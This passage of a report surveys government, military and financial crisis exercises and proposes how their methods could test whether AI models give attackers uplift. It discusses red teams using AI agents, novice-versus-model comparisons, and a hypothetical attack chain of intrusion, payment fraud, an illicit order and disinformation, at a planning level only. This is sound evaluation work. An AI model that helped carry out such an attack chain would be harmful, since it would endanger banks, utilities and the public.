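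FEMA also produced a tabletop version that any company could download and run. The package included facilitator notes and videos from a mock news channel. In the script, FEMA's *National Level Exercise 2012 (NLE 12) Tabletop Exercise (TTX)* (2012), the first video lasts three to five minutes and reports a threat from "The Void", a global network of politically motivated hackers. The story continues over two more instalments.

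Unlike the full-scale exercises, this design lets hundreds of companies face exactly the same events, so their answers are comparable, and each company needs little more than a meeting room. But the video cannot change in response to the players' decisions. In an AI exercise, the format would suit comparing how different banks respond to the same suspicious payment.

The exercise exposed many weaknesses, but Domestic Preparedness, a trade publication, noted that cybersecurity was still among the states' lowest-rated capabilities in 2013, and that many states did not expect to work on improving it. The Department of Homeland Security's *National Preparedness Report* (2013) was more positive, describing important progress but also remaining challenges. Both accounts could be true if the states had started from a low level.

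### Do the findings predict real failures, and does anyone fix them?

TOPOFF 3 showed that officials at every level of government misunderstood the National Response Plan, which DHS had released three months earlier. Hurricane Katrina struck five months after the exercise. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Efforts To Address Lessons Learned* (2009) concluded that problems from TOPOFF 3, and some from before it, recurred during Katrina and again in TOPOFF 4.

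Two examples suggest that the exercises found real faults but that finding them did not lead to repairs. Evaluators reported after each of TOPOFF 2, 3 and 4 that people did not know what the colours of the terrorism alert system required them to do. In 2003, the simulated plague in Chicago did not count as a "major disaster" under disaster law, which limited federal help, and the law had not changed by the next exercise.

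The inspector general's main explanation was that no department could order another to fix a problem. There was also no process for tracking fixes across agencies until 2007. By March 2009 the new tracking system had not produced the required progress reports, and DHS had not released the after-action report on TOPOFF 4, which had taken place 17 months earlier.

It is less clear how impressive the predictions were, because confusion over roles and poor communication occur in many large emergencies, and an experienced official might have forecast them without an exercise. The specific findings, such as the single support team and the gap in the law, are more valuable because someone could act on them.

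Crimson Contagion is the most famous apparent prediction. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran this series of exercises from January to August 2019, ending with a four-day functional exercise, according to the City of Chicago (2019). The series covered 12 states. A contractor, IEM, created artificial case data for the players to analyse. In the scenario, tourists spread a new influenza from China. Officials declared a pandemic 47 days after the first outbreak, and by then they expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

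COVID-19 reached the United States within months of the Crimson Contagion exercise. HuffPost, citing a *New York Times* investigation, reported that a draft assessment had found the country unprepared and that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. The final version, HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), is dated January 2020, the month of the first confirmed American case, which left too little time for even a determined government to fix much.

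Public health experts had expected a serious respiratory pandemic for years, and almost any country would have struggled with one, so the similarity between the two stories does not show that the exercise could predict performance. A better test would be whether the states that did worst in August 2019 also did worst in 2020, and on the same tasks. In HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019), officials credited conference lines with helping them agree on public messages, and it would be useful to know whether the lines also helped in 2020.

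An AI developer has one advantage over these agencies because it controls the model, so it can change a safeguard and repeat the handoff that went wrong. But it cannot change the bank's identity checks or the supplier's ordering rules, so before an exercise starts, each participating organisation should name someone with the authority to fix problems the exercise reveals and agree a date for testing the fixes.

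## How do infrastructure exercises connect computer attacks to physical damage?

The TOPOFF planners decided in advance that each bomb would go off. Exercises for power companies and other essential services often begin with a computer attack instead, and someone then has to decide what the attack breaks. Engineers have to judge whether a hacker inside a utility's network would cause a blackout, so the step from intrusion to outage is a handoff between two domains.

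### From a false command to a dry tap

Suppose an intruder gets into the network of a fictional power company. One of the company's substations supplies a pumping station, which fills a town's water tank. Before the control cell can announce that the taps have run dry, it has to settle several questions:

1. Can the intruder reach the equipment that runs the substation, or only the office computers?
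2. Would that equipment obey a false command, or would a safety device block it?
3. Could electricity reach the pumps by another route?
4. How long would the pumps stay off, given backup generators and crews who can work the switches by hand?
5. How long would the water in the tank last?

Whether a computer attack cuts off a town's water can depend on how quickly a crew repairs the damage. In a hypothetical town that uses 100 cubic metres of water an hour, a full 600-cubic-metre tank lasts six hours after an intruder stops the pumps. If a crew restarts them after four hours, nobody loses water, but if the crew takes ten hours, the town has no water for four. The intruder did the same thing in both cases, so judging an AI system by whether the town lost its water would partly be judging the repair crew.

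Real incidents help keep rulings about physical damage plausible. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand. If a control cell rules that a similar intrusion causes a week-long national blackout, it should be able to explain why crews could not restore power the same way.

Organisers can write the outage into the script, ask an umpire who knows the equipment to rule on it during play, or let a simulator calculate it. A simulator applies the same rules to everyone, which makes runs easier to compare, but it also depends on its builders' judgment. If they left out the backup generators, for example, successful intrusions will look more damaging than they should.

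### Outages that arrive as messages

GridEx is the largest exercise of this kind for the North American power grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has held it every two years since 2011 through its information-sharing centre. More than 370 organisations took part in the eighth edition on 18 and 19 November 2025, up 48 per cent from 2023, according to APPA (2025), a trade association for public power utilities. More than 15,000 people took part in the 2023 edition, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*.

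NERC's planners write one scenario for all participants, and planners at each utility adapt it to their own equipment. In the 2025 scenario, a hostile state attacked the grid in a coordinated campaign. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) lists a sporting event, drones and military threats among the elements. During the two days of "distributed play", as NERC calls it, a control cell near Washington releases scenario events, known as injects, in sequence and staff respond from their usual workplaces, according to the training company SANS. Software shows them the simulated conditions, so an operator may see a substation fail on screen while the real one keeps running.

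The utility therefore decides much of what counts as plausible. This helps because a local engineer knows which substation feeds the hospital and whether its generator works. But a local planner could tone down an attack that would expose an embarrassing weakness. When hundreds of organisations each adapt the scenario, one utility may do worse than another only because it faced a harder attack.

Senior executives and officials hold a separate tabletop exercise, which in 2025 took place the day after distributed play ended. The 2023 exercise took 75 organisations through four stages of combined physical and computer attacks on substations, according to Daily Energy Insider. Its recommendations covered keeping voice and data links working, running energy markets through a long disruption, and coordinating governments with industry. Participants agreed on the recommendations when they met again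 in late March, and several companies had already begun to act on them. This was quicker than the follow-up to TOPOFF, perhaps because a utility can fix its own procedures without waiting for another department.

NERC released its report on the 2025 exercise on 2 March 2026 (APPA, 2026). One of the report's main findings, according to Utility Dive, was that utilities wanted consistent federal guidance on drones in one place and were reluctant to stop a drone in flight because US law treats it like any other aircraft. A utility may therefore have no safe legal way to bring down a drone approaching its substation.

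Cyber Storm covers more industries. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs it every two years. The eighth edition lasted three days in March 2022 and had more than 2,000 participants from about 200 organisations, according to CISA (2022). The ninth, in 2024, concerned a serious computer incident affecting several critical infrastructure sectors.

Cyber Storm participants respond to simulated attacks, and nobody attacks a real network. CISA's planners sit in a control cell in the Washington area with representatives of the participating organisations (CISA, 2022). They send each organisation injects describing what has happened to it, and staff respond under their normal policies. Players use their ordinary communication channels while the planners record the players' actions (CISA, 2024).

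Suppose the control cell tells a dairy company that its refrigeration controls have failed. The dairy's representative can say how soon the milk would spoil, which CISA's staff would not be expected to know. The dairy then calls its maintenance contractor, which is also taking part in the exercise and has just lost its customer records. The control cell invented both failures, but the delay that follows results from decisions the two companies actually made. Cyber Storm is therefore well suited to examining how firms and agencies share information. The participants also help CISA write up the findings. They know best what went wrong in their own offices, but they may be tempted to understate it.

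In GridEx and Cyber Storm, as in TOPOFF, the script guarantees that the attack works, so an evaluator would learn little from either exercise about an AI system used by the attacker.

Military exercises can have the same weakness. The cyber part of Cobra Gold 2026, a multinational exercise in Thailand, involved more than 150 specialists from eight nations. Sprowl (2026), in *Integrated Operations*, describes its scenario, in which computer attacks shut down an air defence radar and an electrical grid, and a cruise missile then gets through. This looks much more like a chain of cause and effect than the simultaneous attacks in TOPOFF, but the organisers would have to rerun the missile attack with the radar working to confirm that losing the radar let the missile through.

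### Live attackers in Locked Shields

The attackers can fail in Locked Shields, a cyber defence exercise that the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training institution in Tallinn, has held annually since 2010. The latest edition brought together more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations, according to CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). It ran from 21 to 24 April, according to the Czech cyber agency's account in CZ Defence's *NÚKIB, as Part of the Polish-Czech Team, Placed Fourth in Locked Shields* (2026).

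The organisers of NATO's Locked Shields exercise build a virtual version of a country's essential systems. Each national or multinational blue team has to keep its systems running while a live red team tries to break in. In 2026 the systems included energy grids, air defence and electronic voting, according to LMT's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO's Locked Shields 2026* (2026). Seven employees of LMT, a Latvian telecoms company, were on the winning blue team, and two were on the organisers' side.

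In Locked Shields, the power stays on if the defenders remove the red team in time. An outage is therefore evidence about how the two sides performed against each other, as long as the virtual grid behaves like a real one. The organisers have to settle most questions about safety devices and alternative routes when they build the grid. They can also test it before the exercise by giving the same command twice and checking that an engineer finds the result believable.

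Exercises of this kind can be run with fewer than 4,000 people. In May 2026, the CR14 cyber range in Tallinn hosted five days of training. Members of the Estonian Defence Forces attacked simulated power and rail networks from several places in the city while American soldiers searched for them, according to the State of Maryland (2026), whose National Guard took part.

Locked Shields tests defenders against specialist attackers. To assess an AI model, an evaluator would instead measure how well novice attackers perform, giving the model to only some of them and keeping the defences the same in every run. Evaluators can also replace the human attacker with an AI agent that attacks a simulated industrial plant, as in the Cooling Tower range.

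CCDCOE's public conclusions about the 2026 exercise are fairly general. According to SecurityWeek (2026), CCDCOE director Tõnis Saar said the teams were strong at detecting and responding to attacks and now needed to apply the lessons in their real work. Without a breakdown of the scores, it is hard to tell whether the teams were equally good at protecting the grid and at explaining a blackout to the public.

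### Adding a blackout to a press statement

Locked Shields scores teams on technical, legal and media work together in a single ranking. Teams defend computers, answer legal questions, and deal with disinformation and political pressure. Latvia and Singapore topped the ranking in 2026.

To add such different results, organisers need to do three things. They score each kind of work by a method that suits it. Software can check every few minutes whether a service is running, while a lawyer has to read a legal opinion and a journalist or press officer has to judge a statement. Next they convert the results to a common scale, such as 0 to 100. Then they choose weights, which state how much each kind of work matters:

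Total = (w₁ × technical) + (w₂ × legal) + (w₃ × media), where the weights add up to 1

Here is how two imaginary teams would fare with invented weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

| | Technical | Legal | Media | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Team B | 90 | 40 | 40 | 70 |

The teams tie, although Team B has excellent engineers and might give its government bad legal advice. If the organisers moved a tenth of the weight from technical work to legal work, Team A would win by five points. The choice of weights is a judgement about how much good legal advice is worth compared with a working power station, so no experiment can show which weights are correct. The organisers should therefore set them before play and publish the separate scores next to the total.

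Scores can also count one mistake several times. Suppose the technicians wrongly blame a neighbouring country for the attack. The lawyers write an opinion about the wrong country, and the press officer publicly accuses it. All three scores drop, although the lawyers may have reasoned well from what they had heard. An assessor could afterwards give the lawyers the correct facts and ask for a new opinion, to check whether the error came from their reasoning or from the information they were given.

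A weighted total suits defenders because their tasks are partly independent, since a clear public warning is useful even if the grid fails. It is a bad way to score an attacker's plan. In the supplier story, someone who scored 90 on the intrusion, the fraud and the false news, but 0 on ordering the stand-in, would average 67.5 even though the plan failed because the order was never placed. The specialist graders and common scale from Locked Shields are useful for an AI test, but the organisers should report the score for each stage separately instead of averaging them.

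Scores from different years are also hard to compare. CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) describes a redesigned scoring system that rewarded collaboration and resilience, along with new cloud-based systems. An official told SecurityWeek (2025) that the organisers would expand the cloud section again in 2026. Changing the exercise keeps it realistic and stops teams from preparing for last year's attacks, but a team's score may then rise because the team has improved or because the new rules suit it. To compare two AI models, developers would have to keep an unchanged version of the range and the scoring.

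### AI agents in Crossed Swords

CCDCOE also runs Crossed Swords, which trains the attacking side. It started as a technical exercise for people such as penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, it now combines offensive cyber operations with kinetic operations, which use physical force. Estonian World's *Cyber exercise Crossed Swords starts in Tallinn* (2025) reports that the 2025 edition also covered information operations, law and cooperation with special forces.

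This mixture produces handoffs that Locked Shields lacks. A special forces team waiting for a hacker to disable a building's cameras needs to know when the cameras will go off and for how long. If the hacker gets into the cameras an hour late, the attack doesn't help the team, even though it worked technically.

*Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025), a slide presentation by the director and deputy director of the exercise's 2025 edition, describes two cyber headquarters, with legal, information and special forces roles. The organisers had been considering where else AI might fit, and marked the possible places on one slide with question marks.

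AI agents took part in Crossed Swords 2026, which ran from 2 to 6 November with more than 250 participants from over 40 countries, according to Teige (2026), in *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill*. Kovacs (2026), in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, reports that the exercise brought agents and Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity initiative, into joint cyber and kinetic training. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reports that NATO operators built and deployed agents with OpenAI's help in an exercise that month, which was probably Crossed Swords.

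The participants had working AI agents, whereas players in most tabletop exercises on the subject only talk about AI. Teige describes the exercise as a test of how AI changes cyber operations and which human decisions are needed to keep those operations under control. For example, it could show whether officers understand what an agent is about to do, or whether they approve its actions too slowly for it to be useful.

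That is different from measuring uplift, and no comparison with similar people who lacked the agents is publicly known. The participants were trained military and civilian specialists who could consult colleagues from the other fields. If an operation went smoothly from the network to the special forces, the reason might have been the agent, the operator who built it or the liaison officer. We therefore can't tell from the exercise whether an agent would help one person without that staff combine a computer attack with a physical one.

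The two headquarters in the 2025 design could be used to start measuring what difference agents make. Both could plan the same operation, one with agents and one without, then swap conditions for a second operation of similar difficulty. Two teams would be far too few for a firm estimate, since one may have the better commander. But the umpires could record what each headquarters gave the special forces and when, then repeat the comparison the next year with new teams.

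## How do financial crisis exercises bring banks, regulators and security staff together?

Rival banks share clearing houses, payment systems and software suppliers, so an attack on one company can stop business at many others. Financial exercises therefore put competitors, their regulators and security specialists into the same fictional crisis.

| Exercise | Who takes part | Scenario | Length |
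|---|---|---|---|
| Waking Shark II (London, November 2013) | About 220 people from banks, market infrastructure, financial authorities and government agencies | A hostile state disrupts wholesale markets | Four hours |
| Hamilton series (United States, since 2014) | Financial firms, the Treasury, regulators, law enforcement | Varies, from insider threats to the loss of all backups | One day each |
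| Quantum Dawn VIII (November 2025) | About 1,000 people, including staff from over 100 financial institutions | A hurricane, a severed cable, a clearing-house outage and a state-backed cyberattack | Three days |

### Waking Shark II and the missing police

Keeling's *Waking Shark II Desktop Cyber Exercise Report to participants* describes an exercise that compressed three fictional days into one four-hour session. The organisers wanted to rehearse how the sector works together, so they did not test individual firms' defences. In the scenario, attackers knocked websites offline and wiped computers as several kinds of stock contract were about to expire on the same day, a busy time for traders.

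Some of the faults needed two kinds of expert. Problems with the files of end-of-day share prices, for example, made it hard for firms to calculate their overnight risk. A security engineer could find a damaged file, but someone from the risk department would have to explain what the damage meant for the firm.

The exercise exposed some basic gaps. Several firms that answered to two regulators did not know they had to notify both. No single body coordinated what the industry told the public. Nobody reported the attack to law enforcement, mainly because no law enforcement officers were in the room. Keeling adds that some players may have wrongly assumed that posting on the industry's information-sharing platform counted as a report.

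The last of these findings matters for designing AI exercises because players tend to call the people they can see. A supplier scenario that leaves out a bank's fraud desk may give the impression that nobody would have contacted it. However, participants also said that the large audience, and possibly the regulators' presence, had stifled discussion, and they suggested smaller breakout sessions.

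Some participants found the scenario's payment problems a major challenge, while others saw little risk and wanted more stress over a longer period. A later British exercise involved 29 firms and infrastructure providers and centred on a long outage at a globally important bank, according to Data Protection Report (2019). The Bank of England concluded that the industry had carried out the recommendations from the previous exercise.

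### From a Hamilton exercise to protected backups

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), through which financial firms warn each other about threats, launched the Hamilton series of exercises in 2014 with the US Treasury and an industry council. Nelson told a Senate committee that financial regulators, the Department of Homeland Security and law enforcement had also taken part (*Testimony of Bill Nelson*, 2018).

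The organisers publish little about the results. FedScoop's *Bank regulators briefed on Treasury-led cyber drill* reported that, after a 2016 exercise on whether a cyberattack could bring down the banking system, a Treasury official confirmed that regulators had received a briefing but declined to give details. FS-ISAC's *Exercises* lists insider threats and crisis communications as themes of the Hamilton exercises but gives no dates for them, so outsiders cannot easily tell when the latest exercise took place.

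One Hamilton exercise did lead to a visible fix. In November 2014, hackers erased much of Sony Pictures' computer infrastructure, including its backups, and the company needed 27 days to restore basic operations. Sheltered Harbor's *Norges Overview Deck* (2025) describes how the exercise applied the same kind of attack to finance. The participants concluded that if a bank lost its systems and backups, the public might lose confidence in other banks too.

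In response, banks, trade associations, clearing houses and technology providers set up Sheltered Harbor in 2016. The scheme works as follows:

1. Each member copies its critical account records into a common format.
2. It stores them in a vault that is isolated from its ordinary network and that nobody can alter.
3. If the member cannot recover from an attack quickly enough, another institution or a service provider uses the records to give customers access to their accounts.
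4. The member repairs its own systems in the meantime.

By April 2018, members held more than 69 per cent of US retail deposit accounts and 56 per cent of retail brokerage assets, according to Nelson. By June 2025, the shares were about 72 and 70 per cent. They probably overstate the protection, because a firm joins before it builds and tests its vault. Independent auditors certify finished vaults, and FS-ISAC runs a separate tabletop exercise on the scheme's response plans.

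The exercise's share of the credit is less certain. Both accounts come from organisations involved in the scheme, and the Sony attack might have persuaded banks to build vaults even without the exercise. But the exercise brought together the people who could pay for a fix and those who could design one. TOPOFF's organisers, in contrast, often found faults that no single department had the power to fix.

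In May 2022, the Treasury ran a simulation with executives from JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and other banks. Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Quietly Test Cyber Defenses at Treasury’s Direction* (2022) reports that the simulation had five threat levels, from minor attacks to an assault on several banks and critical payment systems. An AI assessment could also use graded levels, making the bank's checks stricter in each run. The organisers would learn how strict the checks must be to stop someone who is using the model, which is more useful than knowing only whether a single attempt succeeded.

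### Quantum Dawn and the problem of reconnecting

SIFMA, the main trade association for US securities firms, has run the Quantum Dawn exercise about every two years since 2011. The early editions dealt with attacks on share trading. In 2017, security staff practised on a cyber range on the first day, and the industry rehearsed its crisis communications on the second. MITRE (2021), a nonprofit research organisation, describes a wargaming framework that similarly aims to balance the technical detail of hands-on red-teaming with the business focus of a tabletop exercise.

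An AI assessment could link the two halves more closely. A player using a model would attack the range on the first day, and on the second day the fraud specialists would receive only what that player had obtained.

SIFMA (2026) describes the eighth edition, in which four events overlapped. A hurricane flooded data centres in New Jersey, someone cut a communications cable under the Atlantic, and ransomware hit a fictional clearing house called ACME. A foreign state then claimed responsibility on social media for the cable cut and the ransomware, while new malware appeared.

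The hurricane and the cable cut were parallel incidents, much like the attacks in TOPOFF, but the ransomware set off a chain of decisions. ACME disconnected itself to avoid infecting others, and the main US settlement company cut its own links to ACME. Before ACME could reconnect, its engineers would have to produce evidence that its systems were clean, and risk managers elsewhere would have to decide whether to believe it. ACME could therefore stay cut off even after a technically perfect repair if its engineers explained it badly.

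Participants found the cable cut the hardest part. Only 35 per cent reported having credentials for essential staff, who may need them to reach their offices during a regional emergency. In a poll, nearly two-thirds were highly confident that their organisation could handle several crises at once, but people who have only talked through a cable cut may be wrong about how they would cope. In an AI exercise, organisers could ask each specialist beforehand how far the player will get with the model, then compare the forecasts with the result.

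### Plans for exercises on AI-driven attacks

Experts on a Quantum Dawn panel discussed AI as a threat and as a tool for defenders, but SIFMA does not say that the fictional attackers used it. Financial authorities have since become more worried. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, calls frontier models a "game changer" because they reduce the expertise, time and resources that a sophisticated attack requires.

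The G7 countries held a joint exercise on 18 May 2026 that simulated a large cyberattack on all of them. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part, according to the US Treasury (2026), which did not say whether the fictional attackers used AI. For its two-day exercise in July, FS-ISAC instead chose a crisis over compromised hardware, according to its *Steel Resolve Exercise*.

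An exercise specifically about AI may follow. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said in October that the G7 would run joint exercises to test how the financial system copes with AI-driven attacks (Colliander, *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, 2026). The official communiqué was vaguer, stating that ministers had discussed the risks from frontier AI and ways to strengthen their collective preparedness (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *G7*). Officials had not announced a date by 17 October (EconoTimes, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2026).

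Reports also differ on the purpose. Katayama spoke of testing the financial system, whereas Radiocor, citing the *Financial Times*, described tabletop exercises to assess how dangerous frontier AI agents are. A tabletop exercise suits testing the financial system because it can show whether a finance ministry knows which central bank official to call. Assessing how dangerous an agent is would require a working agent, or test results from one.

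### Breaking into a real bank with permission

In threat-led testing, hired professionals attack a bank's live systems while copying a particular kind of attacker. The Bank of England planned a programme of simulated attacks after Waking Shark II, according to ITPro's *Bank of England to simulate cyber attacks to test threat response*, and launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank followed with TIBER-EU in 2018. The two schemes differ in their details, but a test in either usually goes like this:

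1. The bank identifies its most important services, such as making payments, and appoints a small control group. Hardly anyone else at the bank knows about the test.
2. An intelligence company studies who might plausibly attack the bank and writes a scenario based on how that attacker operates.
3. A red team carries out the scenario. The bank's defenders respond as they would to a real intrusion, and the control group can stop the test if it becomes unsafe.
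4. Afterwards, the red team and the defenders go through the attack together, and the bank draws up a plan for repairs.

Suppose intelligence suggests that a criminal gang usually attacks banks through their contractors and has little patience. The red team would start with a contractor and give up on routes that take months, even if its members could manage them. An AI assessment could limit its red team in the same way, although professionals may struggle to act as if they knew less than they do.

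The secrecy is also worth copying, since defenders cannot prepare for a date they do not know. But a multi-domain test would need a control group drawn from several organisations. A bank's control group can call off an internal alarm, but it may be unable to halt a police investigation that began when the supplier reported a theft.

Under TIBER-EU, the control group may give a stuck red team a "leg-up", such as access it failed to gain itself, so that it can test the rest of the route. In an AI exercise, organisers should start with the smallest hint that might help and record exactly what they gave. If a player needed only the name of the right department to get past the first handoff, the model came much closer to getting them through without help than if they needed a working account.

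As with Locked Shields, adapting the exercise to assess AI would require replacing the skilled attackers with novices and giving only some of them the model. The assessment should also use a replica of the bank's systems, because a novice or an AI agent could damage live systems that a professional would know to leave alone.

### When money pays for the next stage

Financial institutions are mainly the victims in these exercises. But in the supplier story, the attackers also need money to pay for the stand-in, and the bank's computers could work perfectly throughout. A theft large enough to fund one order would be far too small to threaten a clearing house.

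Security staff and crisis managers are therefore the wrong people to judge whether the payment would succeed. Waking Shark II's participants came mostly from wholesale banking, which serves companies and other institutions, and Keeling mentions no financial-crime specialists. Hamilton's law enforcement participants might help, but an exercise in which money is the means of attack would need several other people.

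| Specialist | What they would judge in the supplier story |
|---|---|
| Payment-fraud investigator | Whether the bank would stop the transfer, and how quickly |
| Anti-money-laundering analyst | Whether the movement of the money would look suspicious enough to report |
| Sanctions and export-control officer | Whether the buyer could lawfully receive the money or the material |
| Customer-vetting officer at the seller | Whether the seller would accept this buyer and this source of payment |
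| Financial intelligence officer, who reviews banks' reports of suspicious payments for the government | Whether anyone would connect the payment with the order |

These specialists should write down their checks before the exercise begins. Otherwise, an investigator who has just watched a clever attempt may invent an obstacle that the bank does not have.

They also need to agree on what counts as stopping the plan. Suppose the bank spots the theft and recovers all the money two days later, but the seller has already shipped the stand-in. The fraud investigator might record a success because the victim lost nothing, even though the attackers completed the second handoff and the order that followed it. The control cell should therefore record both when the bank froze the money and when the seller released the goods.

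## How do NATO and the EU rehearse disinformation alongside cyber and military threats?

The supplier story ends with false news that slows down the investigators. NATO and the European Union prepare for a similar mixture on the scale of whole countries, which they call a hybrid threat. *EU and NATO ramp up cooperation as Ukraine war shapes security agenda*, in The Brussels Times, describes hybrid threats as tactics that can combine military and non-military actions, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. For example, a hostile government might cut off a city's electricity, spread a story that the mayor is hiding deaths, and move troops towards the border while denying everything.

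| Exercise | Who plays | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis Management Exercise (CMX) | Staff at NATO headquarters, its two strategic commands and members' capitals | March 2025, with the next due in 2027 |
| EU CYBRID | EU defence ministers | September 2017 |
| EU Integrated Resolve | EU institutions, agencies and member states | 19 October to 20 November 2026 |

Since 2017, an arrangement called Parallel and Coordinated Exercises (PACE) has linked the NATO and EU exercises.

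### A relay from Tallinn to NATO headquarters

Allies use NATO's crisis management exercise (CMX) to practise consulting each other and reaching decisions, so no troops move. The 2025 edition was the 24th since 1992, according to NATO. Germany's defence ministry (BMVg) says organisers built up the scenario in January and February before the main phase in March. The German players came from the chancellery and five ministries, including finance and transport, and could plan only with forces the alliance realistically has.

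NATO has sometimes used the same scenario to exercise its politicians and its technicians. In 2012, its Crisis Management Exercise (CMX) and a technical cyber-defence exercise ran together, with a shared scenario of chemical, biological and radiological attacks and large cyberattacks, according to Eurasia Review's *NATO To Hold Annual Crisis Management Exercise And Cyber Coalition Exercise*.

The 2017 exercises went further, because the results of one were supposed to become the starting point of the next. The Council of the EU's *Exercise Instructions (EXINST) for the EU PACE17 Parallel and Coordinated Exercise* (2017) set out this plan:

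1. On 7 September, EU defence ministers meet in Tallinn for EU CYBRID, a tabletop exercise about a cyber campaign that disrupts military operations.
2. The organisers freeze the ministers' political guidance, modify it if necessary, and give it to EU staff as the opening of PACE17.
3. From 28 September to 4 October, EU staff and member states deal with further cyberattacks and a second storyline about oil shipping companies.
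4. The organisers feed the results into NATO's CMX17 as new events. For the next week, EU and NATO staff receive the same events and respond in free play.

This relay has real handoffs between stages, which the attackers' side of the TOPOFF exercises lacked. But the organisers were free to modify the ministers' guidance, so they could have fixed useless guidance before participants in later stages saw it.

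The EU took its turn to lead in 2018, with an exercise that covered energy, computing, health, shipping, help for citizens abroad and public communication, according to Agence Europe. The later Integrated Resolve exercises also combine fields. In 2022, 20 member states took part in a five-day simulation of hybrid threats, and their ambassadors debated the response. The Council of the EU, European Commission and EEAS's *Hybrid threats* (2022) also describes a live military exercise and an evacuation at an EU delegation. (The EEAS is the EU's diplomatic service.)

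In a 2024 EU crisis exercise, simulated hybrid attacks disrupted electricity and communications, according to The Baltic Times' *EU practices dealing with massive hybrid attacks as part of crisis exercise* (2024). The 2026 scenario was set both inside and outside the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *EU crisis exercise simulates 'hybrid threats' across borders* (2026).

### Four events that might mean nothing

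A hybrid attacker tries to keep each action small enough to explain away. Exercise planners imitate this with ambiguous injects, which are minor scripted events that look harmless until someone connects them.

Planners can start with a complete account of what the attacker did, then work out who would notice each trace. They give every trace an innocent explanation and decide which fact links it to the others. The supplier story might produce these injects:

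| Who sees it | Event | Innocent explanation | Linking fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's IT staff | A finance employee's account logs in at 3 a.m. | She is travelling | The same account approves a payment |
| Bank | The supplier pays a new payee | It has hired a contractor | The payee's money pays for an order |
| Seller of the stand-in | A new laboratory places a small order | It is an ordinary new customer | The order follows the payment within hours |
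| Health department | People post about an illness near a school | A seasonal bug is going round | The posts begin on the day the goods ship |

Suppose each event is three times as likely during an attack as on an ordinary day, the events are otherwise independent, and one day in 1,000 has an attack. Bank staff who know only about the payment should put the chance of an attack at about 0.3 per cent. Someone who knows about all four events should multiply the odds by 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), which gives a chance of about 7.5 per cent, enough to justify a few phone calls but not an accusation. The linking facts would raise that chance much further, but players get them only by asking the right organisation.

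In PACE17, players who needed information filled in a formal request stating what they needed, why, and how urgently, and sent it to the organisation that would hold the answer. The control cell, which the EU calls directing staff, replied for any organisation that was not taking part.

Writing good injects takes several kinds of knowledge. According to the EEAS, the directing staff for a 2024 EU military exercise included people from the United Nations, the Red Cross and a European centre that studies hybrid threats. Planners can also test drafts on outsiders. The NATO Energy Security Centre of Excellence (2026) invited 49 participants to review the scenario and injects for a tabletop exercise planned for November 2026 in Vilnius. Because reviewers learn the answers, they should not play in the exercise afterwards. The Council likewise recommended that PACE17's planners not also be its players.

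The suspects in the PACE17 scenario included an assertive fictional state called FROTERRE, a terrorist group that might hire hackers, and an anti-globalisation movement partly funded by FROTERRE. The organisers reduced the ambiguity by giving players background that mentioned intelligence suggesting FROTERRE was possibly behind many of the cyberattacks, and that fake news was supporting them. Players still had to work out who was responsible and what to do, but they did not have to connect the hacking with the disinformation themselves.

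Participants in a hybrid-threat exercise expect an attack rather than treating it as a one-in-1,000 event, so even weak clues will convince them. Organisers could run some sessions with no attack, in which every clue has an innocent explanation, and count false alarms as well as missed attacks. In an AI test, a 3 a.m. login to a finance employee's account should appear only if the player using the model really gets into that account.

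### Who plays the public?

A simulated media feed can be as simple as a web page or inbox that only the players can see. The control cell posts invented news reports and messages from members of the public. Players publish their own statements, and the control cell replies while posing as reporters, worried parents or hostile accounts. For PACE17, the EEAS communications team planned to make a "Breaking News" video introducing the crisis and to help release events during play. Each injected event was to begin and end with "EXERCISE" repeated three times, which would reduce the risk of confusion if one leaked.

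Someone also has to decide what the public believes after seeing the feed. Suppose the rumour about the school appears at eleven and the health department issues a denial at noon. If the script has angry parents arriving at two, they will arrive no matter how good the denial is. Alternatively, an umpire can read the denial and decide that it calms most people, or that its vague wording makes things worse. This gives the players a realistic sense that their words matter, but it relies on the umpire's guess about how thousands of people would react.

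The Council's instructions for PACE17 contain no method for working out public reaction, and the exercise probably did not need one because the Council wanted to evaluate procedures. It asked players to concentrate on activating crisis arrangements and working with other institutions instead of solving the fictional crisis. The exercise could therefore show whether EU and NATO press officers coordinated their messages, but not whether the public would have believed them.

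### News reports that require a security clearance

NATO and the EU have 23 members in common, but neither can give the other orders. In PACE17, each set its own aims and drew its own lessons, which it would share as far as possible. The EU also had to connect three crisis systems of its own, run by the Council, the Commission and the EEAS. To manage this, the organisers took turns leading and had staff deal directly with each other. The two organisations have since started cooperating earlier in the process. NATO's *Eleventh progress report on the implementation of the common set of proposals* (2026) describes staff from both helping to plan Integrated Resolve 2026 and CMX27.

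European preparedness is still fragmented despite these measures, according to *Not just an addendum* (2026) by EUISS, the EU's security research institute. The paper calls for an EU capability to plan for resilience. *EU-NATO relations* (Himmrich and Raynova, 2017) had earlier suggested that an independent agency could carry out joint programmes, which would partly protect them from opposition by countries that do not belong to both organisations.

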